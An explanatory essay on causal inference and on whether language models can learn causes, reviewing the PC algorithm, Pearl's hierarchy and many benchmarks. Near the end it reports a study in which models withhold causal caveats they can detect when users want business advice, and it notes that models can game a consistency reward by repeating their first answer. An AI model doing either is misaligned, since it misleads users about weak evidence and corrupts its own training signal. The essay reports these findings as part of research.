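Two versions of a message game, adapted from an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, have different causal structures. In both, Ana, Ben and Cleo each write down yes or no, and each listener writes down what they hear but mishears one time in ten. In the first version, Ana tosses a coin to choose her answer and tells Ben, who tells Cleo what he heard. This is a chain, Ana → Ben → Cleo. In the second, Ben tosses the coin and tells both of the others. This is a fork, Ana ← Ben → Cleo.

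Both versions produce exactly the same data, so you can't find out who tossed the coin by watching the game, however long you watch. Ana's and Cleo's notes match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and once you know what Ben wrote, Ana's note gives you no further information about Cleo's. Graphs that imply the same independencies, as these two do, are called Markov equivalent.

We could tell the chain from the fork by making Ana write yes every time, whatever she saw or heard. In the chain, she passes her yes to Ben, and Cleo ends up writing yes 82% of the time. In the fork, Ana influences nobody, so Cleo still writes yes 50% of the time. This experiment can't distinguish the fork from a chain that runs backwards from Cleo to Ana, because Ana influences nobody there either. To tell those two apart, we would have to control what Cleo writes and watch Ana.

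A collider produces different data. Suppose Ana and Cleo toss separate coins and both tell Ben, who writes yes if the results match. Ana's and Cleo's notes are independent, but once you know Ben's, you can work out one from the other. The opposite happens in a chain or a fork, so researchers can recognise a collider without doing an experiment.

The PC algorithm, which gets its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, makes use of this difference:

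1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. For each line, test whether the two variables are independent. If they aren't, test whether they become independent given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. When a test finds independence, remove the line and record which variables were given.
3. Find every trio X – Z – Y with no line between X and Y. If Z is not among the variables recorded when the line between X and Y was removed, Z is a collider, so draw X → Z ← Y.
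4. Add any arrows that are now forced, because the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop. Leave the other lines without arrows.

Gutmann's slides include a useful example from Pearl for trying this out. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both make the grass wet, and wet grass is slippery. The example has five variables, so the algorithm starts with ten lines, one between each pair.

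Step 2 removes five of the links between variables. Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. Season, rain and sprinkler are each independent of slipperiness given wetness, and the season is independent of wetness given both rain and the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler are independent without conditioning on wetness, so step 3 makes wetness a collider, with arrows coming from both. Step 4 then points an arrow from wetness to slipperiness, because an arrow from slipperiness to wetness would make wetness a collider for rain and slipperiness too.

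The lines from the season to rain and to the sprinkler never get arrows, because the data don't rule out that turning on the sprinkler might change the season, which might then change the rain. We know from outside the data that this is absurd. Someone who didn't know could turn the sprinkler on by hand in random weeks and see that the season doesn't change in response.

The algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable is a common cause of two measured ones, and that the graph is "faithful", meaning that no two effects cancel out exactly. If exercise burned calories but increased appetite by just enough to make up for it, exercise and weight would look independent, and the algorithm would wrongly remove the line between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small sample a near-cancellation looks the same. One wrong test result in step 2 can also lead to wrong arrows later.

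### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that problems like the coin toss are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower rung do not determine the answers to all questions on a higher one. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention, there are no exceptions. The theorem holds even with complete knowledge of the lower rung, so neither more data nor more computing power removes this limit.

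In one example, half of a group of patients take a treatment and half of the group recover, with no correlation between treatment and recovery. This could happen because the treatment does nothing, which is the obvious explanation, or because a quarter of the patients needed it to recover and never took it. In the second case, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

A randomised trial would show which explanation is right, but a similar problem comes up one rung higher. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half. If a patient took it and died, she would have died anyway under the first explanation but lived without it under the second. The trial's results fit both explanations equally well, so a court deciding whether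 the treatment killed her would need other evidence.

Machine learning has the same difficulty in practice. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour went with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, however, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did. Testing on more unedited images would never have revealed this disagreement.

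The theorem is about data alone. With added assumptions, observations can be enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. In the kidney-stone example, the added assumption was the graph. If a graph includes every common cause, observations are enough to calculate the effect of any intervention in it. If some common causes are hidden, whether the effect can be calculated depends on where they are in the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models have the same graph and produce the same observational data, but setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other.

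In other graphs, you can calculate an effect even when that seems impossible. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. They cover when you can ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or drop an intervention because it makes no difference. Other researchers later proved that these rules are complete, meaning that if an effect can be calculated from the graph and the data, some sequence of the rules will derive it. A computer with the right graph can therefore do this part of causal reasoning mechanically. Getting the right graph is usually harder, and a person or an AI system could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

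Assumptions are not enough without data, either. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) stress in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* that a correct graph can still give wrong answers if the probabilities used with it are wrong. A doctor who knew that stone size affects both the choice of treatment and its result, but guessed the success rates, could still recommend the wrong operation.

The theorem applies to people as well as machines. A person who had only ever observed the world, and who assumed nothing about it, would face the same limit as a machine in that position. People know a great deal about causes because they also move things and see what changes, and learn from others who have already tried. They also make assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects. A machine could do all of this too, so the theorem alone doesn't imply that people have an advantage. Its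 implications for language models depend partly on how much their training text contains about other people's experiments and explanations.

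## Whether a model trained on text can learn causes

The causal hierarchy theorem is the basis of a common argument that language models cannot know about causes:

1. A language model only reads its training text, so its data are passive.
2. Passive data do not determine what causes what.
3. So a model trained on text cannot have causal knowledge.

Step 2 is correct if the data are purely observational and the learner assumes nothing else. In the message game with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the same notes fitted two games in which controlling Ana had different effects on Cleo. Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a program that calculated such effects from observations alone would have to give two different answers to the same input. A larger network can't do that either. The argument therefore depends on whether text is purely observational data.

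### Pearl's criticism of machine learning

Pearl made the best-known version of this argument in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the science writer Dana Mackenzie. They placed machine learning on the lowest rung of the ladder, association. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu (2025) recount Pearl's comparison of deep-learning systems to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall. A deep-learning system learns to predict the shadows but does not learn that solid objects cast them. Pearl's remedy was to give machines causal models and rules for reasoning with them.

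Pearl partly changed his mind after trying ChatGPT. In September 2023 he told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle from *The Book of Why* in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT's first answers strayed from the question, for instance to the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting it answered that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner, and Pearl gave this an A+. But the puzzle had been in print for five years, so the training text may have included the answer. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model, and expected it to need the same coaching on a vaccination puzzle with the same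 structure.

He also told Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He gives a more accurate explanation in another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, where he says that language models don't violate the restrictions, because they read descriptions of the world that people have already interpreted. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from rung-one data, but text contains information from all three rungs.

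Pearl remains sceptical. In Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he said some mathematical limits are "not crossable by scaling up". His example was hospital data, which usually reaches chatbots only after doctors have interpreted it. He told The Peterman Post that the real test would be to give an AI system raw patient data and some experiments to run, but no articles. He doubts that a language model could pass. Most doctors would struggle too without their textbooks, but Pearl points out that babies learn which toys make a noise by playing with them.

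Step 1 is also out of date for models that learn partly by reinforcement. A model that changes a program, runs it and sees a test fail has intervened and observed the result. Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because, he said, a chess program learns from its own moves but can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried. That is too strict, since chess programs often find good moves in positions that never came up in training. But he is right that trying two actions separately doesn't always reveal what they will do together.

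### Causal facts and causal reasoning

A model trained only on text can still get information about interventions. If a medical journal reports that researchers assigned a drug by coin toss and that treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones, a reader learns the result of an intervention without treating anyone. Similarly, a report of what Cleo wrote when someone controlled Ana's note would settle a question that no number of ordinary rounds could settle.

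Readers have to assume that authors are honest and competent. For centuries doctors wrote that bloodletting cured fevers, and a model trained only on their books would probably agree, as would a medical student of the time.

Wu and Yu claim that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism by answering questions from the higher rungs after learning only correlations in text. This claim confuses correlations between words with correlations between events. A model may learn only which words follow which, but some of the sentences it learns from state causes, such as "smoking causes cancer". GPT-4 is therefore good evidence against Pearl's 2018 view of what machine learning could do, but no evidence against the theorem.

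Wu and Yu's distinction between reasoning from data and reasoning from knowledge is more useful. Their main evidence is *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), in which Kıcıman and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 could name the cause in a pair of variables 97% of the time. The models also scored 92% on counterfactual questions and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes. With only two variables, such as altitude and temperature, "altitude affects temperature" and "temperature affects altitude" are Markov equivalent, so they can't be distinguished by tests of independence. The models succeeded by recalling what they knew about the named variables, which they could not have done if the variables had been called A and B.

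Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots" for this reason. In their view, as Roy and Parbhoo (2026) summarise it in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, a model recites correlations between causal facts in its training text and does no causal inference. For example, it has read that altitude affects temperature and repeats this when asked. Such a model would do well on familiar causes and badly on new ones.

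The parrot theory may describe some models well, but it doesn't show that text can teach only facts. Text also contains methods, for example in textbooks on causal inference. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vashishtha and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on written demonstrations of causal rules, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The networks then applied the rules to graphs more complex than any in their training, which they could not have done by reciting facts. Wu and Yu raise the possibility that causal inference is just a very abstract kind of pattern recognition. If so, showing that a model recognises patterns would not show that it can't reason about causes.

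### Learning to experiment by reading

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that people can learn about causes because they can run trials when something interests them, and that ChatGPT picks up knowledge and decision-making by imitation. Lampinen and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) by training agents to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training, but afterwards they could experiment and use causal links absent from the recordings.

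A model can learn from recordings how to discover new causes, because a good strategy can stay the same when the causes change. Suppose each recording shows someone facing three levers, one of which opens a box. The person pulls each lever, sees which one works and uses it from then on. If a different lever later opened the box, a learner that had copied "use the left lever" would fail, but one that had copied "try each lever, then use the one that worked" would learn from its own experiment which lever to use.

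Explanations can help when the recordings are ambiguous. If the working lever was always both red and on the left, someone watching would need an explanation such as "it worked because it was on the left" to know whether colour or position mattered. According to Xun, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations let agents generalise even when two possible causes always occurred together in training.

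The result assumes that the learner can intervene after training and that its training data show someone experimenting competently. Agents with tools can intervene, but a chatbot answering from memory cannot. The internet contains many descriptions of experiments, but few record every action and its result.

### What an adaptable agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This holds regardless of the agent's training or internal design.

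The message game shows roughly how the proof works. An agent gets a point for guessing Cleo's note correctly. With probability r, we make Ana write yes, and otherwise we make Cleo write no. The agent knows r but not which of these we did. If p is the chance that Cleo writes yes when we control Ana, the overall chance of a yes is r × p, and the agent should guess yes only when this is above one half. If Ana's message reaches Cleo through Ben, p is 0.82, so the agent should switch from no to yes when r passes 0.61. If Ben tells both Ana and Cleo, p is 0.5 and guessing yes is never better. We can work out p from where the agent switches, and so tell which game it is playing. An agent that always switches in the right place must therefore have this causal information in some form, even if nobody can find a graph inside it.

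The theorem assumes that the agent is told how conditions have changed, that the changes can affect any variable relevant to its task, and that its decision doesn't alter those variables. The last assumption may hold for a forecaster, but it usually fails for a doctor choosing a treatment. The agent must also perform well across the whole range of changes, and nobody has tested a language model that thoroughly.

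The theorem therefore doesn't show that language models have causal models, but it makes the parrot theory testable. A model that only recited facts would have to fail under some of these changes, so the theory would become hard to defend for a text-trained model that kept succeeding as testers altered more of its environment.

### A proof about similar graphs

Roy and Parbhoo claim to have proved that language models can't learn to discover causes from fine-tuning on correct answers, training on preferences between answers, or examples in the prompt. In their task, a model reads which variables correlate and which are independent, then judges whether a statement about the causal graph must be true.

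They treat all of these methods as kernel predictors. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and a kernel predictor scores an input by its similarity to the training examples. Two very similar inputs must therefore get similar scores. Formally, the scores of a right and a wrong answer satisfy:

score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ is close to zero when the two answers are nearly identical, B limits the size of the predictor's weights, and κ limits the size of its representation of an answer. If B and κ are both 1, the largest possible gap is 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, because longer problems share more of their text. Increasing the number of variables from 6 to 24 would then cut the largest possible gap to a quarter.

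The inequality is correct, but it limits only the size of the gap. A model that chooses the higher score can still be right when the gap is tiny, though noise can more easily change its choice.

The proof also requires the kernel, the network's measure of similarity, to stay fixed. This is approximately true in "lazy" training, where the network's parameters change very little, but Roy and Parbhoo cite work showing that a network must leave this regime to learn new representations. The proof fits reasoning models especially poorly, because they learn by extensive reinforcement learning, which it doesn't cover, and they write many intermediate steps. The estimate of δ assumes that the reasoning for the right and wrong answers differs only in the last step. If a model worked through the PC algorithm, the right and wrong reasoning would probably diverge much earlier, when the model checked a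 particular independence.

The paper's main example also contains a mistake. The paper says that a chain and a fork are not Markov equivalent and require opposite answers, although it also says that they produce the same correlations and independencies. A chain and a fork with the same middle variable are Markov equivalent, as the message game shows, and the paper's appendix treats them that way. The task asks what must be true in every graph that fits the facts, and the facts are the same for both graphs, so the correct answer is too. Nobody could tell these two graphs apart from the information given, so failing to do so isn't a weakness of language models. The inequality could still matter for graphs that imply different independencies.

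Roy and Parbhoo propose a way around the obstacle. A language model suggests candidate graphs, and an outside program picks a question whose answer depends on which graph is right, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The language model answers, and the program updates the probability of each graph. The program assumes answers are right 90% of the time, so with two equally likely candidates, one answer raises the graph it supports to 90%, and a second agreeing answer raises it to about 99%.

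No experiment takes place. The variables are just letters, so there is no real system to intervene on, and the language model has only the facts in the original problem. If those facts don't settle what an intervention would do, a confident answer adds no information. The paper assumes that the model's answers about interventions are usually right, but where the facts fit several graphs, that assumption supplies the missing information.

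Asking small questions raised the score of the open model GLM-5.1 on an existing benchmark from 34 to 93 out of 100. This suggests breaking the problem up is useful, which a reasoning model can also do for itself. The paper's new test, with up to 24 variables, is weaker evidence because the correct answer to every question is no. GLM-5.1 scored 83% on it with the new method, while a program that always answered no would score 100%.

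### Training on interventions

If text can contain interventions, more of them might improve a model's grasp of causes. Xun tested this in July 2026 with a network of 25.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It was trained on symbols instead of text and learned from simulated worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, raising X always raised Y, but a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, much as difficult cases made the better kidney-stone treatment look worse.

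Xun trained six versions of the network, increasing the share of interventional examples from 0% to 100%, and showed each one a few observations from a test world before asking about an intervention. In order of increasing share, the versions got the direction of the effect right 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of the time. Xun attributes the 50% for the version trained without interventions to luck. As the share rose, the networks predicted larger effects, but usually still in the wrong direction. They had learned from training that interventions have effects, but they took the direction from the correlation in the test observations.

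The records in the prompt mattered much more. Xun compared three networks trained only on questions about interventions, each with a different kind of record in its prompts, on the same 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

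A perfect reader of such noisy records would make about as many errors as the four in the last row. Xun also took the network trained on both observations and interventions and removed the observations from its prompts. Without retraining, it got 7 of 9 worlds right, so it had learned to use interventions but didn't do so when observations were also present. Relying on the correlation was reasonable, because it pointed the right way for most pairs of variables in training.

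The last row also counts against the impossibility argument. The network in that row never intervened on anything and only learned to predict the recorded results of interventions, yet it could usually identify which way a cause worked from new records.

A network of 930 million parameters still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds when given both kinds of record, compared with 3 of 50 when given only interventions. But it also predicted almost no effect in most worlds of the second kind, so it may have needed more training. The experiment suggests that more interventional data may not fix the problem by itself. It is weak evidence about large language models, because they can read that one set of figures came from a survey and another from a randomised trial.

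### Whether models know the frequencies

Answering many causal questions requires accurate frequencies as well as the right causal graph. In November 2025 Plečko and colleagues tested whether language models know such frequencies, using ten American data sources on subjects such as health, income and crime. For example, they asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" with the shares in a national survey. A model scored 0 if it did no better than a simple guess, such as treating all answers as equally likely, and 100 if its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones.

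The best average score was 22 on simpler questions and 17 on those that combined several facts about a person. This method may understate models' knowledge, because a model that correctly rates "no" as more likely may give it almost all the probability. When Plečko and colleagues asked for the percentage directly, the best scores rose to 41 and 33. On a subset of the harder questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models. But giving the overall average for every group would have scored 46, more than any model.

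Plečko and colleagues conclude that we should also doubt these models' answers about interventions and counterfactuals. That doubt is fair for a question such as how much a treatment would reduce diabetes among women of 45, because the answer depends on the frequencies. It is much less relevant to whether smoking causes cancer, which a model can answer without knowing how many people smoke. They also compared the models with survey data, not with people's own answers, and people may not know these figures any better than the models do.

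Plečko and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, this time with access to the web so that it could look the figures up instead of remembering them. It scored 0 on all of them again. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so newer agents may do better.

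## People and language models on the same causal problems

Most tests of causal reasoning in language models, including Plečko and colleagues' test of frequencies, have no human participants. But for *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Dettki, Wu and Rehder gave more than 20 models the same 11 questions that 48 New York University students had answered for a study published in 2017.

Every question was about a collider, a causal structure in which two causes share one effect. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. A question might describe a society with low mobility and low urbanization and ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that interest in religion is low. The questions give no frequencies, so there is no single correct number. Researchers can only check whether someone's answers fit together as they should for two independent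 causes.

### Explaining away

Suppose that burnt toast and steam from a shower each occur on half of all mornings, independently of each other. Each sets off the smoke alarm 80% of the time. The table shows how often the alarm would sound over 200 mornings, first if nothing else sets it off, and then if other things set it off half the time:

| | Mornings | Alarm, no other causes | Alarm, with other causes |
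|---|---|---|---|
| Toast and steam | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Toast only | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Steam only | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 25 |

If only steam or burnt toast can set off the alarm, and it sounds when there is no steam, the toast must have burnt. On the 88 mornings with both an alarm and steam, the toast burnt on only 48, or 55%. The probability of burnt toast is 45 percentage points lower with steam because the steam accounts for the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away. Before anyone hears the alarm, though, steam is no evidence about the toast, which burns half the time with or without steam.

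The students explained away by only about 10 points. They also thought one cause was more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Most of the models explained away much more strongly and treated the causes as independent, though a minority linked them as the students did.

Older models gave more mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with the same students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro didn't explain away at all, and linked the causes even more than the students did. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students did.

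One theory is that people imagine only a few possible situations before they answer, starting with those where everything is present or everything is absent, so someone who stops early has imagined mostly cases in which the causes occur together. In the 2025 comparison, this theory fitted the students' answers slightly better than a standard causal model, with an average of about four imagined situations.

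### When allowing for other causes is wise

People also allowed more for causes that the question didn't mention. The 2026 study measured this by fitting a formula to each set of answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if their cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. In the smoke-alarm example, both strengths are 0.8, and b is 0 in one column and 0.5 in the other. Most models' answers implied stronger causes and a smaller b than people's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating the stated causes as the only ones.

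This makes people's weak explaining away look more reasonable. When other things often set off the alarm, steam should lower the probability of burnt toast only from 64% (45 of 70) to 52% (49 of 94), a drop of 12 points, which is close to the students' 10. This probably doesn't fully justify their answers, because earlier research found that people often explain away less than they should. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle.

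Linking the two causes is harder to defend. Steam doesn't help predict burnt toast, however many other things set off the alarm. The link would make sense if something such as a rushed morning caused both, but the descriptions gave no reason to suspect that.

Allowing for unmentioned causes is an error in an exam question that rules them out. But in a real kitchen, someone who hears the alarm and sees no steam should consider a house fire as well as burning toast. The questions didn't specify which kind of problem they were, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference between people and models.

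They also tested the models with the variables' names replaced by meaningless strings, and with irrelevant sentences added. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. Many other models explained away less when the prompt contained irrelevant text, but telling them to think step by step mostly reversed this. No students took these versions, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

### Causes in written passages

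In *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people did better than every model on a reading test with three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. In one passage, part of a patient's heart muscle died because a blocked artery went untreated for four hours. The three questions about it cover what caused the damage, what a procedure to open the artery would do, and whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

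People scored 95.8% on causes, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 93.5%, 84.7% and 77.5%. In about half of its counterfactual errors, a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose a statement with no support in the passage.

Li and colleagues' choice of passages may have disadvantaged the models. To stop models from answering from memory, they kept only causes and effects that three models, including GPT-5, did not identify as linked without the passage. This was sensible, but it may also have selected the links that are hardest for models to infer. The strongest models tested are also about a year old. Even so, a 13-point gap on counterfactuals is large, and the students' biases about colliders don't seem to have stopped people from following a story.

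### CLadder and Corr2Cause

Researchers have tested many more models on two benchmarks of formal causal inference, CLadder and Corr2Cause. The results below are for models only. Ordinary people would be a poor comparison, since answering CLadder's questions takes roughly a college statistics course and a pen and paper.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions, in 2023. A program picks a causal graph, a type of question and some probabilities, turns them into a short story and calculates the answer, which is always yes or no. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), the usual set has 10,112 questions covering all three rungs of the ladder of causation. Some questions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that general knowledge doesn't help.

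In one question, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The task is to decide whether talent affects effort in this group. The correct answer is no. Admission is a collider, so an admitted student with little talent probably worked hard, even though neither trait affects the other.

In 2023 GPT-4 got 70% of CLadder's questions right, and 62% of the counterfactual ones, where guessing would get 50%. Vamosi tested Qwen3, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which got 84% overall and 72% on counterfactuals. When it debated its answers with a second model, those scores rose to 89% and 80%.

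Corr2Cause tests causal discovery with the kind of task that Roy and Parbhoo studied. A model is given a list of correlations and independencies and must judge whether a claim, such as that A directly causes B, follows from it. The designers generated every possible graph for a given number of variables and grouped those that are Markov equivalent. A claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the group.

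Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a program that rejected them all would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of a model's accepted claims that are valid, and r is the share of valid claims that it accepts. GPT-4 had a p of 21% and an r of 48%, which gives an F1 of 29, compared with 20 for random guessing.

Reasoning models did much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a prompt that listed the steps of the PC algorithm, and it scored 66. When they split the algorithm into four prompts, it scored 84. This shows that o3-mini could carry out a causal discovery method fairly reliably, but the researchers had told it which method to use.

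### How far to trust CLadder

By 2026 the best reasoning models scored about 95% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argued that such scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. They used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. They also trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, using only superficial features such as a question's length, its phrases and which of its numbers was larger.

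Some of the results, in percentages of correct answers, were:

| System | All questions | Collider questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, immediate answer | 84.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

The random forest did well because the questions follow patterns. Many questions about an intervention first give the probability of the outcome without it and then the probability with it. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even if the question lists five others. The collider questions are easier still, because the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no.

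Clarke and colleagues then removed information that the models should have needed. Deleting the background and the description of the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. With some or all of the probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Trivial changes sometimes had a larger effect. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

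They conclude that newer models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. That may be partly true, but their table of results doesn't fit it well. A model that relied on the random forest's shortcuts would be perfect on collider questions and no better than chance on the counterfactuals in the last column. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did much better than that on the counterfactuals. It could have learned other patterns that the forest's features don't capture, so this doesn't prove it was reasoning.

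A model can score above chance with information missing without relying on a shortcut. Someone who knows that 90% of patients recover with a drug, but not how many recover without it, should guess that the drug helps. CLadder scores are therefore consistent with real causal reasoning but don't prove it.

The models did much worse on another benchmark, CounterBench. Its counterfactual questions resemble CLadder's, but every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. It is strange that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored so close to 50%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also score about 50%, so the cause may be how the models read the questions. The forest's score suggests that CounterBench also has exploitable patterns.

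### Recognising a causal problem

The questions in both benchmarks are obviously about causes. Models do worse when they have to notice this themselves. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on datasets with traps such as Simpson's paradox. The easiest version of each question named the confounder and asked about the paradox, while the hardest just asked whether the treatment worked. The best model, o4-mini, averaged 41% when it answered directly and 43% when it could write code to analyse the data. Its score for direct answers fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest, but with code it still scored 33% on the hardest.

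In one example, the data showed how a drink affected health, and the researchers changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was good for people when it was called HealthPlus and bad when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always called it beneficial, which was wrong half the time.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and people only graded answers. Nobody could reliably estimate an effect by reading more than 500 rows of raw data, so the scores with code are a fairer measure. People can be swayed by a brand name.

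Newer models had similar trouble when a user wanted advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to show a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem like this.

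Each model answered cautiously 92% to 100% of the time when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, but only 7% to 18% of the time when it asked for management advice. In five of the scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help to justify one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, without naming any problem. The share of cautious answers rose to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to between 93% and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

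The models could find the problems but rarely mentioned them unless prompted. Okumura attributes this to their tendency to be helpful. The experiment can't isolate the effect of that tendency, because the academic prompt changed the context and also explicitly asked about causes. It also had no human comparison, and a consultant preparing a slide for a management meeting might leave out the same warnings.

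### Open-ended counterfactuals

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six models on 220 broad questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no correct answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, scored the responses. Half the score was for the share of causal links that the response supported, and half for meeting requirements specific to the question, such as keeping to the premise.

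GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect. This fault appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of those from the other models. GPT-5.5 also drifted from the premise much less often than the others.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of counterfactual reasoning, but they had people check only the scoring, not answer the questions. A good historian might also score 65, since short essays about alternative histories usually skip steps. GPT-5.4 might favour answers from another OpenAI model. The test is more useful for comparing models' faults than for comparing models with people.

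### Training on causal problems

An obvious remedy is to train models on many causal problems, which a program can generate easily. This raises scores quickly, but much of the gain can disappear when the problems change. On Corr2Cause, a small language model called RoBERTa reached an F1 of 95 after training, then fell to 55 when researchers reworded the problems. GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables, although the names don't affect the answers.

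Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on CLadder. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80% on newly generated questions, and after 16,000 all scored above 94%. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. If the models had been learning to reason, the largest should probably have learned faster.

Size seemed to matter more for whether the training carried over to CounterBench, where all four had started at about 50%:

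| Model | Parameters | CounterBench score after 4,000 CLadder examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 59.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | 71.5% |

The improvement is real, but its meaning is uncertain. The models come from three different families, so they differ in more than size. They also all did worse than the random forest, which suggests that what carried over may have been a pattern common to both tests.

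Training without an answer key has a similar problem. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had small models answer a question, then answer it again with one fact changed, and then again with the change reversed. The first and last answers should match, so a match can serve as a training reward. Lin and colleagues warn that a model may simply learn to repeat its first answer, and they had to stop training early to prevent this.

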